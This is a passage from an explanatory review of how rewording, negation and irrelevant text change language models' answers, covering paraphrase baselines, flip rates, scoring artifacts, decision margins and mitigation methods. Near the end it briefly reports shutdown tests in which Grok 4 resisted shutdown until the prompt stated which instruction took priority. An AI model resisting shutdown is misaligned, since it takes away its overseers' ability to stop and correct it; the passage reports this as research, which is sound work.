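That advantage is most consistent on GSM8K, where all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 percentage points when accuracy was averaged over the wordings. The models may have seen the original problems in training. Or perhaps one paraphrase in twenty has lost a detail needed for the solution, which would lower the scores of strong and weak models by similar amounts. The paper's stricter screening makes faulty paraphrases less likely to explain the inconsistency as a whole, but a few could still account for much of this drop.

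*Same Question, Different Answers* also counts the questions that a model gets right on at least one wording. In some cases this adds 30 percentage points to the model's accuracy, which the paper attributes to knowledge that the model doesn't reliably retrieve. That probably explains some of the gain, but a model that gives two dates similar probabilities will also produce the right one for some wording if enough wordings are tried. The higher accuracy is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the model knows.

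### Nine ways to ask about insurance

Unstable answers matter more when somebody can choose the wording to get the answer they want. US judges often interpret a contract by asking how ordinary people would understand its words, and some federal judges have included chatbot answers in their opinions. In one case, the question was whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models give stable answers to such questions. They took 138 short insurance disputes and asked 15 models, 14 open ones and GPT-4, whether the policy covered the loss. Each model received every dispute with nine versions of the question. Seven of them ask for a yes or a no:

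| Version of the question | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered |
| Is John not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered |

The other two versions offer "John is covered" and "John is not covered" as options A and B, in either order.

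Purushothama and colleagues found that slight changes to a question's format could lead the models to very different conclusions. The models' judgements also correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who read the same disputes.

Only some of these versions test harmless rewording. Three put "not" into the question and another asks whether the model disagrees, so a consistent model has to answer "yes" to some and "no" to others. A model that always said "yes" would be implying that John is covered in four versions and not covered in three. Its judgement about the insurance would look unstable, although its real fault would be ignoring negation, as in the previous section's tests. "Is John not covered?" is also awkward for people, because "no" can mean either "no, he isn't" or "no, that's wrong".

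The number of disputes on which a model gives both verdicts is a poor measure of how unstable it is, because misreading a negation in one of nine questions is enough to add a dispute to the count. The fairest tests of pure rewording are the pairs of questions that differ only in the order of "yes or no" or of the two options.

### Changes that happen without any rewording

Rewording doesn't always have a measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts about what to deal with first. In one, a healthy dog stands in five centimetres of water, and an e-reader falls in beside it. Models often move the dog first, even though it is in little danger and the e-reader is getting wet. Their written reasoning often contains a rule such as "living beings come before property".

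The researchers edited this reasoning in three Qwen models and let the models continue to a decision. Removing the rule lowered the share of choices that put the person or animal first by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Paraphrasing the rule without changing its meaning didn't lower the share. But the researchers edited the models' reasoning, not the user's question, and individual decisions could have changed even if the average didn't.

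The same benchmark shows how much models can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Li and colleagues gave nine models from 2026 every prompt four times, at the lowest available reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol switched between the two actions on about 8% of the prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 35% and GLM 5.3 Flash on 38%. A researcher who had reworded the prompts between attempts could easily have blamed these switches on the new wording.

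The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability p, and the program samples its answer at random according to that probability. Two independent answers to the same prompt differ if one is "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, the model gives different verdicts on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of repeated pairs, even though the wording is unchanged. The figure is 18% at p = 0.9 and about 2% at p = 0.99.

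A real wording effect can reduce the number of flips. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7. The answers to the two versions then differ with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, slightly less than the 0.48 for two runs of the original prompt, because the edit moves the model further from an even split between "yes" and "no".

Taking the majority of three answers, as some studies do, barely reduces disagreement in this example. With p = 0.6, the majority is "yes" 64.8% of the time, so two majorities disagree about 46% of the time.

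Always picking the most probable token, as in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removes this source of flips but exaggerates the effect of an edit when the probabilities are close. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the verdict flips every time.

### Flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes, treats every change alike.

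Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can also measure how far they moved. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P be the probabilities of the possible answers before the edit, Q the probabilities afterwards, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities it is

KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

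where the sum runs over the possible answers k. The JSD is 0 if the edit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and 1 if the two versions have no possible answer in common.

Two edits that each lower the probability of "yes" by ten points show how the measures can disagree:

| Probability of "yes" | Does the most probable answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 |

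The JSD is larger for the edit that doesn't flip the verdict, because going from 5% to 15% triples the probability of "no". The flip rate counts changes a user would notice, while the JSD can detect an effect before it is large enough to change an answer. However, the JSD requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for some models, and it is hard to apply to long answers.

### The paraphrase baseline

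Suppose a researcher replaces "he" with "she" in a patient's description and the model changes its diagnosis. The model might be responding to gender, or it might have changed its diagnosis after any edit of that size. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that distinguishing these cases requires a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much the model's answers change when the text is reworded but keeps its meaning.

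One study took 919 diagnosis questions from the medical exam set MedQA, leaving out those in which the patient's gender mattered. It tested two versions of each question, one with the gender words swapped and another with one randomly chosen sentence paraphrased. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1, with eight billion parameters, changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the paraphrase. The first figure alone would therefore suggest a more serious gender bias than the comparison supports.

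The difference is about seven questions out of 919 (p = 0.27), so there is no good evidence that swapping the gender affected this model more than an ordinary rewording did.

A larger version with 70 billion parameters changed its answer less often after both edits, but the gap between the edits was wider. It changed its answer 7.4% of the time after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a difference of about 13 questions. The difference was statistically significant for both flip rate (p = 0.038) and JSD (p = 0.016). The paper's abstract mentions only the smaller model, so readers could easily conclude that gender never matters in this test.

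#### Matching the size of the edit

A fair baseline has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A mismatched baseline could therefore hide the effect of a one-word gender edit or exaggerate the effect of a complete rewrite.

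They therefore built each paraphrase to measure:

1. Count the share of tokens that the edit under test changes.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the same share.
3. Measure the result, tell GPT-5.2 how far off it was, and try again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt comes within half a percentage point, use the closest one that doesn't change too much.

For a gender swap that changed one token, for example, the paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in a patient's account of an ache.

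#### The paired test

Some cases are close calls, and almost any edit will move the model's answer. To allow for this, the test compares the two edits within each case. If x is the original prompt, x′ the version with the edit under test and x″ the paraphrase, the difference for case i is

Dᵢ = JSD(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − JSD(xᵢ, xᵢ″)

where JSD(x, x′) means the divergence between the model's answers to the two prompts. A positive Dᵢ means that the edit under test moved the answer further than the paraphrase did. The test then asks whether the average of these differences over all N cases is too far above zero to be a matter of luck:

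t = (average of D) / (standard deviation of D / √N)

The flip rate gives only one number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues used resampling to check whether the difference between the two flip rates could be due to chance. They drew N cases at random from the original N, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference, and did this 1,000 times. If the difference is rarely zero or below, it is unlikely to be due to which cases happened to be chosen.

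The researchers also checked that the method detects an obvious effect. They swapped the gender words and asked the models "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for the 70B version, which the test easily detected. Adding one year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect the answer, produced a significant result on only one of five measures for the 8B model, and that one was barely significant (p = 0.046).

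#### What remained of an earlier result

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a 2025 study that reported that changes of gender and style influenced models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. MedPerturb has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, about managing at home, visiting a clinic, and using resources such as lab tests. The four edits swap the gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks.

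The researchers ran 120 tests across two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about six would be significant even if none of the edits had more effect than paraphrasing, so the researchers used a stricter threshold of about 0.004. Only five tests passed, all for colourful language on the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the matched paraphrase.

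The five significant tests are all based on the same answers, so together they show only that one edit affected one model on two questions. Even this effect may be slightly overstated. The colourful edits often rewrote more than half of the text, and GPT-5.2 couldn't always change that much without changing the meaning, so some of the baseline paraphrases changed less of the text than the edits they were supposed to match.

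The other 115 tests also don't show that gender and uncertain language have no effect. A hundred cases are too few to detect small differences, and some questions left little room for flips. For example, the 8B model answered "yes" to 99% of the original prompts about resources. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also raise the baseline, which makes real effects harder to find. The reanalysis does undermine the claim that the original data showed a special sensitivity to gender.

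Repeating an unchanged prompt controls for randomness in a model's answers, but it can't show whether the model reacts to the content of an edit or to being given different words. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt and found that edits caused more variation than repetition in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, however, the variation did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap.

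#### Finding a bias that is really there

The method did find gender bias in another dataset. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They then swapped the gender words. This time they predicted the direction of the change, expecting "professor" to become less likely when the person was made female.

To measure direction, they used the log-odds of "professor", which is log[p / (1 − p)] if p is its probability. They coded a swap to female as d = +1 and a swap to male as d = −1, and estimated β in

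change in log-odds = β × d + random error

The change is relative to the baseline version of the same biography. Across 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.5 for both models, and chance can't plausibly explain this. If a model considers a person equally likely to be a professor or a nurse, changing the person's gender from male to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

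Very few biographies were that evenly balanced. The log-odds typically differed by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer. For Qwen3-32B, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase, so someone who looked only at flip rates might have called the model unbiased.

This example also points to a weakness in the tests that find no effect. Flip rate and JSD measure how much an answer changes, but not in which direction. Suppose paraphrases push the model towards "yes" in half of the cases and towards "no" in the other half, while a change of race pushes it equally far but always towards "yes". The paired test would find no difference between the two, even though only the change of race has a systematic effect.

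That could matter for another reanalysis in the paper. In DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark, models make decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. In 70 of its scenarios, describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes had an effect significantly larger than that of the matched paraphrases. But Yang and colleagues tested only the size of the effects here, because they considered their regression less suitable for comparisons with a single reference person. Comparing the average direction of the demographic changes with that of the paraphrases would better show whether the models treat the groups differently.

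### Errors in scoring

Sometimes the model's answer stays the same and only the grading program's verdict changes. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording reported in the literature. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, using twelve templates that varied the instructions and the answer format, such as letters or numbers for the options.

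A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer letter as the next piece of text, and count the most probable letter as its answer. This works if the model is about to write "B", but if it is about to write "The correct answer is B", all the letters may have low probabilities, and the most probable one may not be the answer the model would have given. A change of template can therefore make the score inaccurate without changing the model's written answer.

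Hua and colleagues compared the conventional scoring method with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read each response and decided whether it matched the right answer. With the conventional method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

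The ranking of the models became steadier too. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same models. Adding three proprietary models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90, probably because the stronger models stay near the top whatever the template.

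On the maths benchmark, the conventional scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the model judge's, so a model judge isn't essential.

These findings count against any study that relies on a rigid answer format, including the ARC paraphrases of Navarro Carranza. They apply less clearly to the insurance questions. Purushothama and colleagues also read the verdict from the first token's probability, but they added the cue "Final answer is:" to get the models to answer immediately, and compared the results with answers extracted by hand.

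Better scoring doesn't remove all the flips. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. About a quarter of the questions therefore got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others, which the researchers present as minimal variation. Questions that the model always got wrong also count as agreement, which may help explain the high figure for SimpleQA.

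Twelve templates give an answer many chances to change, so 27% is not comparable with a flip rate for a single edit. The study also reworded only the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves. It gives good evidence that scoring errors produced many of the large swings in accuracy and ranking, but weaker evidence that models are insensitive to wording.

### Flips that averages hide

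In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, to measure how much individual answers change while the average score stays stable. They put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before each question instead of paraphrasing it. The question itself stays the same, which avoids the usual doubt about whether a paraphrase has changed the meaning. But users seldom begin with pages of nonsense, so the results don't show how often ordinary rewording would change an answer.

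Each model answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten passages. For question i, let Δᵢ be the change in the share of right answers. The usual comparison takes the average of Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also took the average of its absolute value:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Two sets of 20 random answers would differ somewhat even if the nonsense had no effect, and taking the absolute value makes every such difference positive. The researchers estimated this noise by repeatedly drawing both sets from the answers to the plain questions, and subtracted it. They made the same correction to the average drop on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting for Gemini.

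| Model | Without nonsense (% right) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Drop on the worst-affected tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

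GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, but gains elsewhere offset the loss, so a test based on average accuracy would miss the change. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning, but it was affected too. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect on the models.

These figures partly support Hua and colleagues, since most current models' average scores are fairly stable. They also support the finding in *Same Question, Different Answers* that individual answers are much less stable. A company comparing two models on a benchmark may not care about flips that cancel out. But if someone asks a model a single question about a contract or a diagnosis and the wording flips the answer to a wrong one, it doesn't help them that another user's answer flipped to the right one.

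It is also hard to predict which answers will change. The effects on individual questions in MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a question that the nonsense made harder for one model was no more likely to become harder for another. Questions that three model judges rated as ambiguous were not affected more than others. Effects tended to be larger on questions that the model answered inconsistently without the nonsense (a correlation of 0.21 in the more careful analysis), but this inconsistency didn't predict whether the nonsense would help or hurt.

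## Why one word can change an output, and what reduces the effect

Even pages of random letters change only some of a model's answers, and the affected answers differ between models. This is partly because a model is sometimes already close to giving the other answer, so almost any edit can make it switch.

### The decision margin

On a yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" depends on a single number z, the log-odds:

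P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If z is above zero, "yes" is the more probable answer, and if z is below zero, "no" is. The distance between z and zero is the decision margin. Suppose a new word lowers z by 0.4:

| z before | P(yes) before | z after | P(yes) after | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.45 | Flips to "no" |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 2.54 | 0.93 | Stays "yes" |

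An edit flips the answer only if it pushes z towards zero by more than the margin. A push of −0.4 flips only the questions with z between 0 and 0.4. The flip rate therefore depends on how many questions in the test have z near zero, as well as on the model. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 flipped less often on school maths than on obscure facts.

When two options are almost equally probable, a word that has nothing to do with the question can change which one a model favours. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model. Partway through an answer, the model had written "While they are not a", and its most probable next word was "complete" (14.4%), ahead of "significant" (12.1%). Deleting the word "and", 17 words earlier, lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" at 12.1%, so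 "significant" became the most probable word. The log-odds between the two words moved by only about 0.5, but that was enough to reverse their order because they had started less than 0.2 apart.

The evidence that flips are more common on uncertain questions is consistent but not strong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with random letters, the effects were only slightly larger on questions that a model already answered inconsistently. Yang and colleagues' results with biographies also fit this pattern, since a real gender bias almost never changed an answer when the margins were large.

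A large margin protects a verdict against harmless edits, but it also helps to explain why models miss edits that should change the answer. If z is 5 and adding "not" lowers it by 3, the verdict stays "yes" even though the model responded strongly to the new word. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that the more confident open models had been in their original answer, the more often they repeated it when the question was negated.

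When a model writes out its reasoning, every word has its own margin. If an edit had an independent 1% chance of changing each of 200 words, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most such changes are harmless, because the same step can be written in many ways, but a change to a number or an operation can lead to a different answer.

The margin tells us which verdicts are fragile. It doesn't tell us why an irrelevant word moves z at all.

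### Common and uncommon text

One explanation is that models handle common text better than rare text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) inferred this in *Embers of Autoregression* from the fact that developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They expected models to do better when the task, the answer or the input was common, even on tasks where this should make no difference.

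Simple ciphers gave some of the clearest results. When every letter in a sentence had been moved 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded it correctly 51% of the time if the original sentence was probable and 13% of the time if it was improbable. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer on the internet than a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as the fluent but wrong "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

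Two further experiments changed only the wording or format of a question. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The prompt came in three versions:

- the bare instruction
- the instruction after a sentence saying that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit
- the instruction after the sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input"

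Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned temperature. McCoy and colleagues used only numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of 10, to make it less likely that the models had memorised the answers. This ruled out 99.8% of the conversions in a sample of internet text. Mentioning Celsius may have helped because this formula mostly appeared in that context in the models' training data.

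The third version's effect is harder to explain. Its extra sentence adds no information to the bare instruction, but it also raised both models' accuracy significantly (p < 0.01). Frequency might still be the cause if the longer prompt looks more like the exercises in the training text, but the experiment didn't measure how common each wording was.

In the other experiment, models had to multiply two three-digit numbers. GPT-4's accuracy was 46% when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). For GPT-4, only the differences between alternating capitals and the other three formats were statistically significant. Alternating capitals are rare, but they also split words into unusual tokens, so rarity may not fully explain the lower accuracy.

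*Adam's Law* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing paraphrases that differ in how common they are. It proposes a "textual frequency law".

Phrase frequency can also distort benchmark scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that a model loses marks if the right option uses a phrase that was uncommon in its training data. Suppose a test scores a model by the probability it gives to each option, and the model gives 2% to "precipitation", the right answer, and 5% to "sunshine". The test marks the model wrong, although it would have given "rain" 30%. The paper's remedy is to paraphrase every option, right and wrong, and compare the highest-scoring phrasing of each. This shows whether the model can recognise the answer in at least one wording. It doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording, and the paper says that measuring robustness would require an average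 over phrasings.

Reasoning models reduced some of these effects but didn't remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the work with a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The model decoded between 47% and 92% of the cipher messages, depending on how probable the hidden sentence was. It did far better than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38.

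The effect of rare tasks was weaker and easier to miss. At first o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but it wrote far more reasoning for the second.

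McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model also predicts the text of its written-out steps, so it may drift towards probable steps or favour a line of reasoning because its conclusion looks plausible. This could also explain why thinking sometimes led models back to the famous version of an edited puzzle. However, o1-preview dates from September 2024, and most of these tests varied the task or the answer, not the wording. The frequency account is therefore a plausible but untested explanation of wording effects in the models of 2026.

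### How wording shows up inside a model

Researchers can also compare the numbers that a model computes for two wordings. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether these numbers reflect shared words more than shared meaning. They used sets of three sentences, such as these:

- Original: "The black dog chases the white cat."
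- Paraphrase: "The white cat is being chased by the black dog."
- Distractor: "The white dog chases the black cat."

At each layer, they turned every sentence into one list of numbers by averaging over its tokens or taking the last one. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

The tests covered Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Shared words caused failures in every layer, though fewer in the later ones. Versions of a model with and without training to follow instructions gave similar results up to about the middle layers, after which the instruction-trained versions improved faster. Rizwan and colleagues infer that most of the effect comes from the original training on next-word prediction.

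This doesn't show that the models confuse the sentences when they answer questions. The distance between two lists combines hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two sentences with nearly the same words can be close overall even if a few of the numbers record which animal is black, and the model may rely on those few.

Other evidence suggests that part of what a model computes carries over between wordings. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes experiments that copy a model's internal numbers from one prompt into another to make it carry out a different task. This mostly worked even when the two prompts described the task in different words, though less often than with identical wording. Averaging the numbers over four phrasings appeared to reduce this drop, perhaps because it cancels out what is specific to each phrasing.

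#### When harmless edits move the numbers more

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a more basic problem with this kind of evidence. He measured how strongly the numbers a model computes at different positions in a multiple-choice prompt vary together, and how editing the prompt changes this pattern. Edits that changed the meaning altered the pattern in the late layers more than superficial control edits did. But harmless rewrites also altered it strongly, sometimes more than changes of meaning did.

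A large change in a model's internal numbers after an edit is weak evidence that the model treated the edit as a change of meaning. The numbers have to differ between "closed" and "shut" even when the meaning is the same, or the model couldn't quote the sentence correctly. Studies of a model's internals therefore need a paraphrase baseline as much as studies of its answers do.

Eliasof also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which the edited prompts had as many tokens as the originals. In one prompt, Alice is left of Bob and the question is who is on the left. Changing "left of" to "right of" in the first sentence reverses the answer, while renaming the two people Clara and David doesn't. In both models tested, the reversal changed the late layers more than the renaming did. But there were only 30 such comparisons for one model and 20 for the other. The measure also treats the correct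 and incorrect options separately, and only the reversal swaps them, so some of the difference comes from the measure itself.

Such a measure can change very little even when the model's behaviour changes a lot. When Eliasof replaced one wrong option with a copy of another, accuracy could fall markedly while the pattern hardly changed.

#### Tracing a change of political stance

Researchers have to change a model's internal numbers to find out which ones affect its answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) did this with 239 policy statements from websites that help voters choose a party. One statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. The dataset already included two reversed versions of each statement, one with "not" and one with an opposite such as "unable". Where the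 grammar allowed, the researchers added up to four rewrites meant to keep the meaning, such as putting the statement in the passive or replacing "request" with "make a request for".

Two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, rated their agreement with each statement thirty times on a scale from 1 to 7. A flip means that the stance was wrong relative to the original, so for a negated statement the model failed to reverse its view. Each model's highest flip rate for any kind of rewrite was 27.0% for the smaller Gemma model, 19.0% for the larger Gemma model, 23.0% for the smaller Qwen model and 14.3% for the larger Qwen model. Failures to reverse were more common than changes after harmless rewrites.

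The larger models look steadier in a count that includes only pairs in which the model took a clear side both times. But the larger models were neutral or undecided more often, so the count leaves out many of the statements with small margins, where a flip is most likely.

Some of the harmless rewrites may also change the meaning slightly. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request" suggests a contrast with some other document, which the original doesn't. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand but acknowledge that small differences in meaning may remain.

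They then traced the change of stance with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the original statement and save the numbers that each layer computes at the last position of the prompt, just before the rating.
2. Run the rewritten statement, but at one layer replace the numbers at that position with the saved ones.
3. Measure how much of the difference between the two sets of ratings disappears. A score of 1 means that the original ratings return completely, and 0 means that nothing changes.
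4. Repeat for every layer, and for the two main parts of each layer separately.

Replacing the full output of middle-to-late layers brought the original ratings back most reliably. Replacing only one part of a layer did much less.

Copying the last layer's numbers at the last position must restore the rating, because the model computes the rating from those numbers. But restoration begins well before the last layer, which suggests that the stance has largely reached the final position by then. Huang and colleagues say that the method finds places where a repair is sufficient and doesn't show where the sensitivity to wording began.

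The results were similar for harmless rewrites and for reversals. For the reversals, the researchers traced only the pairs in which the model had correctly changed its stance. Justified and unjustified changes therefore seem to affect the answer by much the same route, so blocking that route to make the model steadier would probably also block changes it should make.

### Suppressing one word of the prompt

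Jiang and colleagues tried to remove only the unjustified influence. Their method looks for a word in the prompt that strongly affects the response but that the model itself considers irrelevant:

1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The program deletes each prompt word in turn and measures how much this changes the average log-probability of the response, word by word.
3. Starting with the most influential word, the program asks the model whether the response depends on it, and stops at the first "no".
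4. It sets the stored numbers for that word to zero, so that later steps can no longer draw on them directly.
5. The model answers again.

On GSM8K, the school maths set, this raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 81.2%. Among the questions where the program suppressed a single word that the model had labelled irrelevant, 23.0% got a different final answer, at least in this small model: 13.5% went from wrong to right, 4.6% from right to wrong, and 4.9% from one wrong answer to another.

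The gain depended on which word the program suppressed:

| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K (% right) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3 |
| Most influential word that the model calls irrelevant | 81.2 |
| Another irrelevant word, chosen at random | 75.6 |
| Least influential irrelevant word | 74.5 |
| Most influential word that the model calls relevant | 71.7 |
| Most influential word, without asking the model | 44.2 |

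Suppressing almost any irrelevant word helped by two or three points, so the choice of word accounts for perhaps two thirds of the gain. The gain fell to 5.5 points when the researchers sampled five answers to each of 300 questions instead of always taking the most probable word.

The last row is misleading as evidence that the relevance check is essential. For any question, the model labels the most influential word either relevant or irrelevant, so the version without the check should suppress the same word as one of the two filtered versions. Those versions got 28.3% and 18.8% of the questions wrong, so even if they never failed on the same question, accuracy without the check should be at least 52.9%. It was 44.2%, so the unfiltered version must have suppressed words that the others could not. These were probably numbers, since the paper mentions a "numeric guard" elsewhere. If so, the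 drop in accuracy mainly shows that a maths problem is hard to solve with a number missing.

Across five benchmarks, the method's average gain was 3.9 points for Qwen-3.5-4B and between 1.1 and 1.5 points for three larger models. In a timing test of five questions per model, answering took 2.6 times as long as normal for Qwen-3.5-4B and 1.9 times as long for Gemma-3-12B. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so users of closed models can't apply it.

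### Several wordings, one answer

Anyone can reduce the effect of wording by asking a question in several ways and combining the answers. Suppose z varies across harmless rewordings in a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. About 20% of the wordings have a z below zero and produce a "no". A majority vote over five independent wordings produces a "no" only 6% of the time. Averaging z over the five reduces the standard deviation to 0.6/√5 = 0.27 and the share of "no" answers to 3%.

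Voting takes five answers instead of one, plus the work of writing and checking the paraphrases. It is more useful for making a verdict repeatable than for making it correct, because it strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. If "no" is correct in this example, asking once gives the right answer 20% of the time and voting only 6%. This fits the result in *Same Question, Different Answers* that voting over paraphrases rarely improved accuracy.

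Paraphrasing can also change or remove a word that matters to the judgement. If a program that rewrites the valve log drops "later" from three of the five versions, the majority verdict will be about a log with a different meaning from the original.

### Training and asking

Developers can instead train a model to give the same answer to different wordings. One way is to add a penalty during training for each pair of texts that mean the same:

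penalty = (z(x) − z(x′))²

The penalty is zero if the two log-odds are equal. This method adds no computation when the model answers, but someone has to supply pairs of wordings that really mean the same thing.

Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. In Rizwan and colleagues' comparison, the two embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did poorly when it changed only a property, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. The training seems to have made them sensitive to the most obvious differences between texts, but not always to smaller ones.

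Training on matched pairs with different answers addresses this more directly. It worked almost perfectly for the two older models in Tan and Blanco's tests of "not", but the training and test examples came from the same narrow set. UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on the more varied passages of CondaQA, still did far worse than people. Matched pairs also take a lot of work to make, because somebody has to write each edit and work out the new answer.

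Training cannot settle what a user meant by an ambiguous question. If somebody asks whether mammoths were alive in December, the model can reply, "Do you mean last December?" The user then has to send one more message, which is worthwhile when a mistake is likely or serious enough. If the model would pick the wrong reading 30% of the time and each mistake wastes ten minutes, a question that takes one minute to answer saves two minutes on average.

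It is hard to tell when a model should ask for clarification. A probability near 50% may mean that the question has two readings, or that the model lacks the information to answer, in which case the user can't help. With an edited riddle, the model may give the old answer with high confidence and so not ask. The shutdown tests suggest how much clarification can help, since Grok 4 almost stopped resisting once the prompt stated which instruction took priority, but in those tests the developers knew in advance what to clarify.

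### How steadiness can make a model miss changes

Training a model to ignore harmless edits can make it ignore important ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this problem with image classifiers trained to keep the same label when an image changed slightly. The researchers made small changes that altered what people saw in the image, but the classifiers kept the old label. Some of these classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that no change of that size would affect their label, and they mislabelled the changed images because that guarantee held.

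The same reasoning applies to text. If a model never changed its verdict when one word was changed or added, it would rightly give the same verdict after "shut" replaced "closed" in the valve log. But adding "later" reverses the right answer, so the model would have to be wrong about the log either with "later" or without it.

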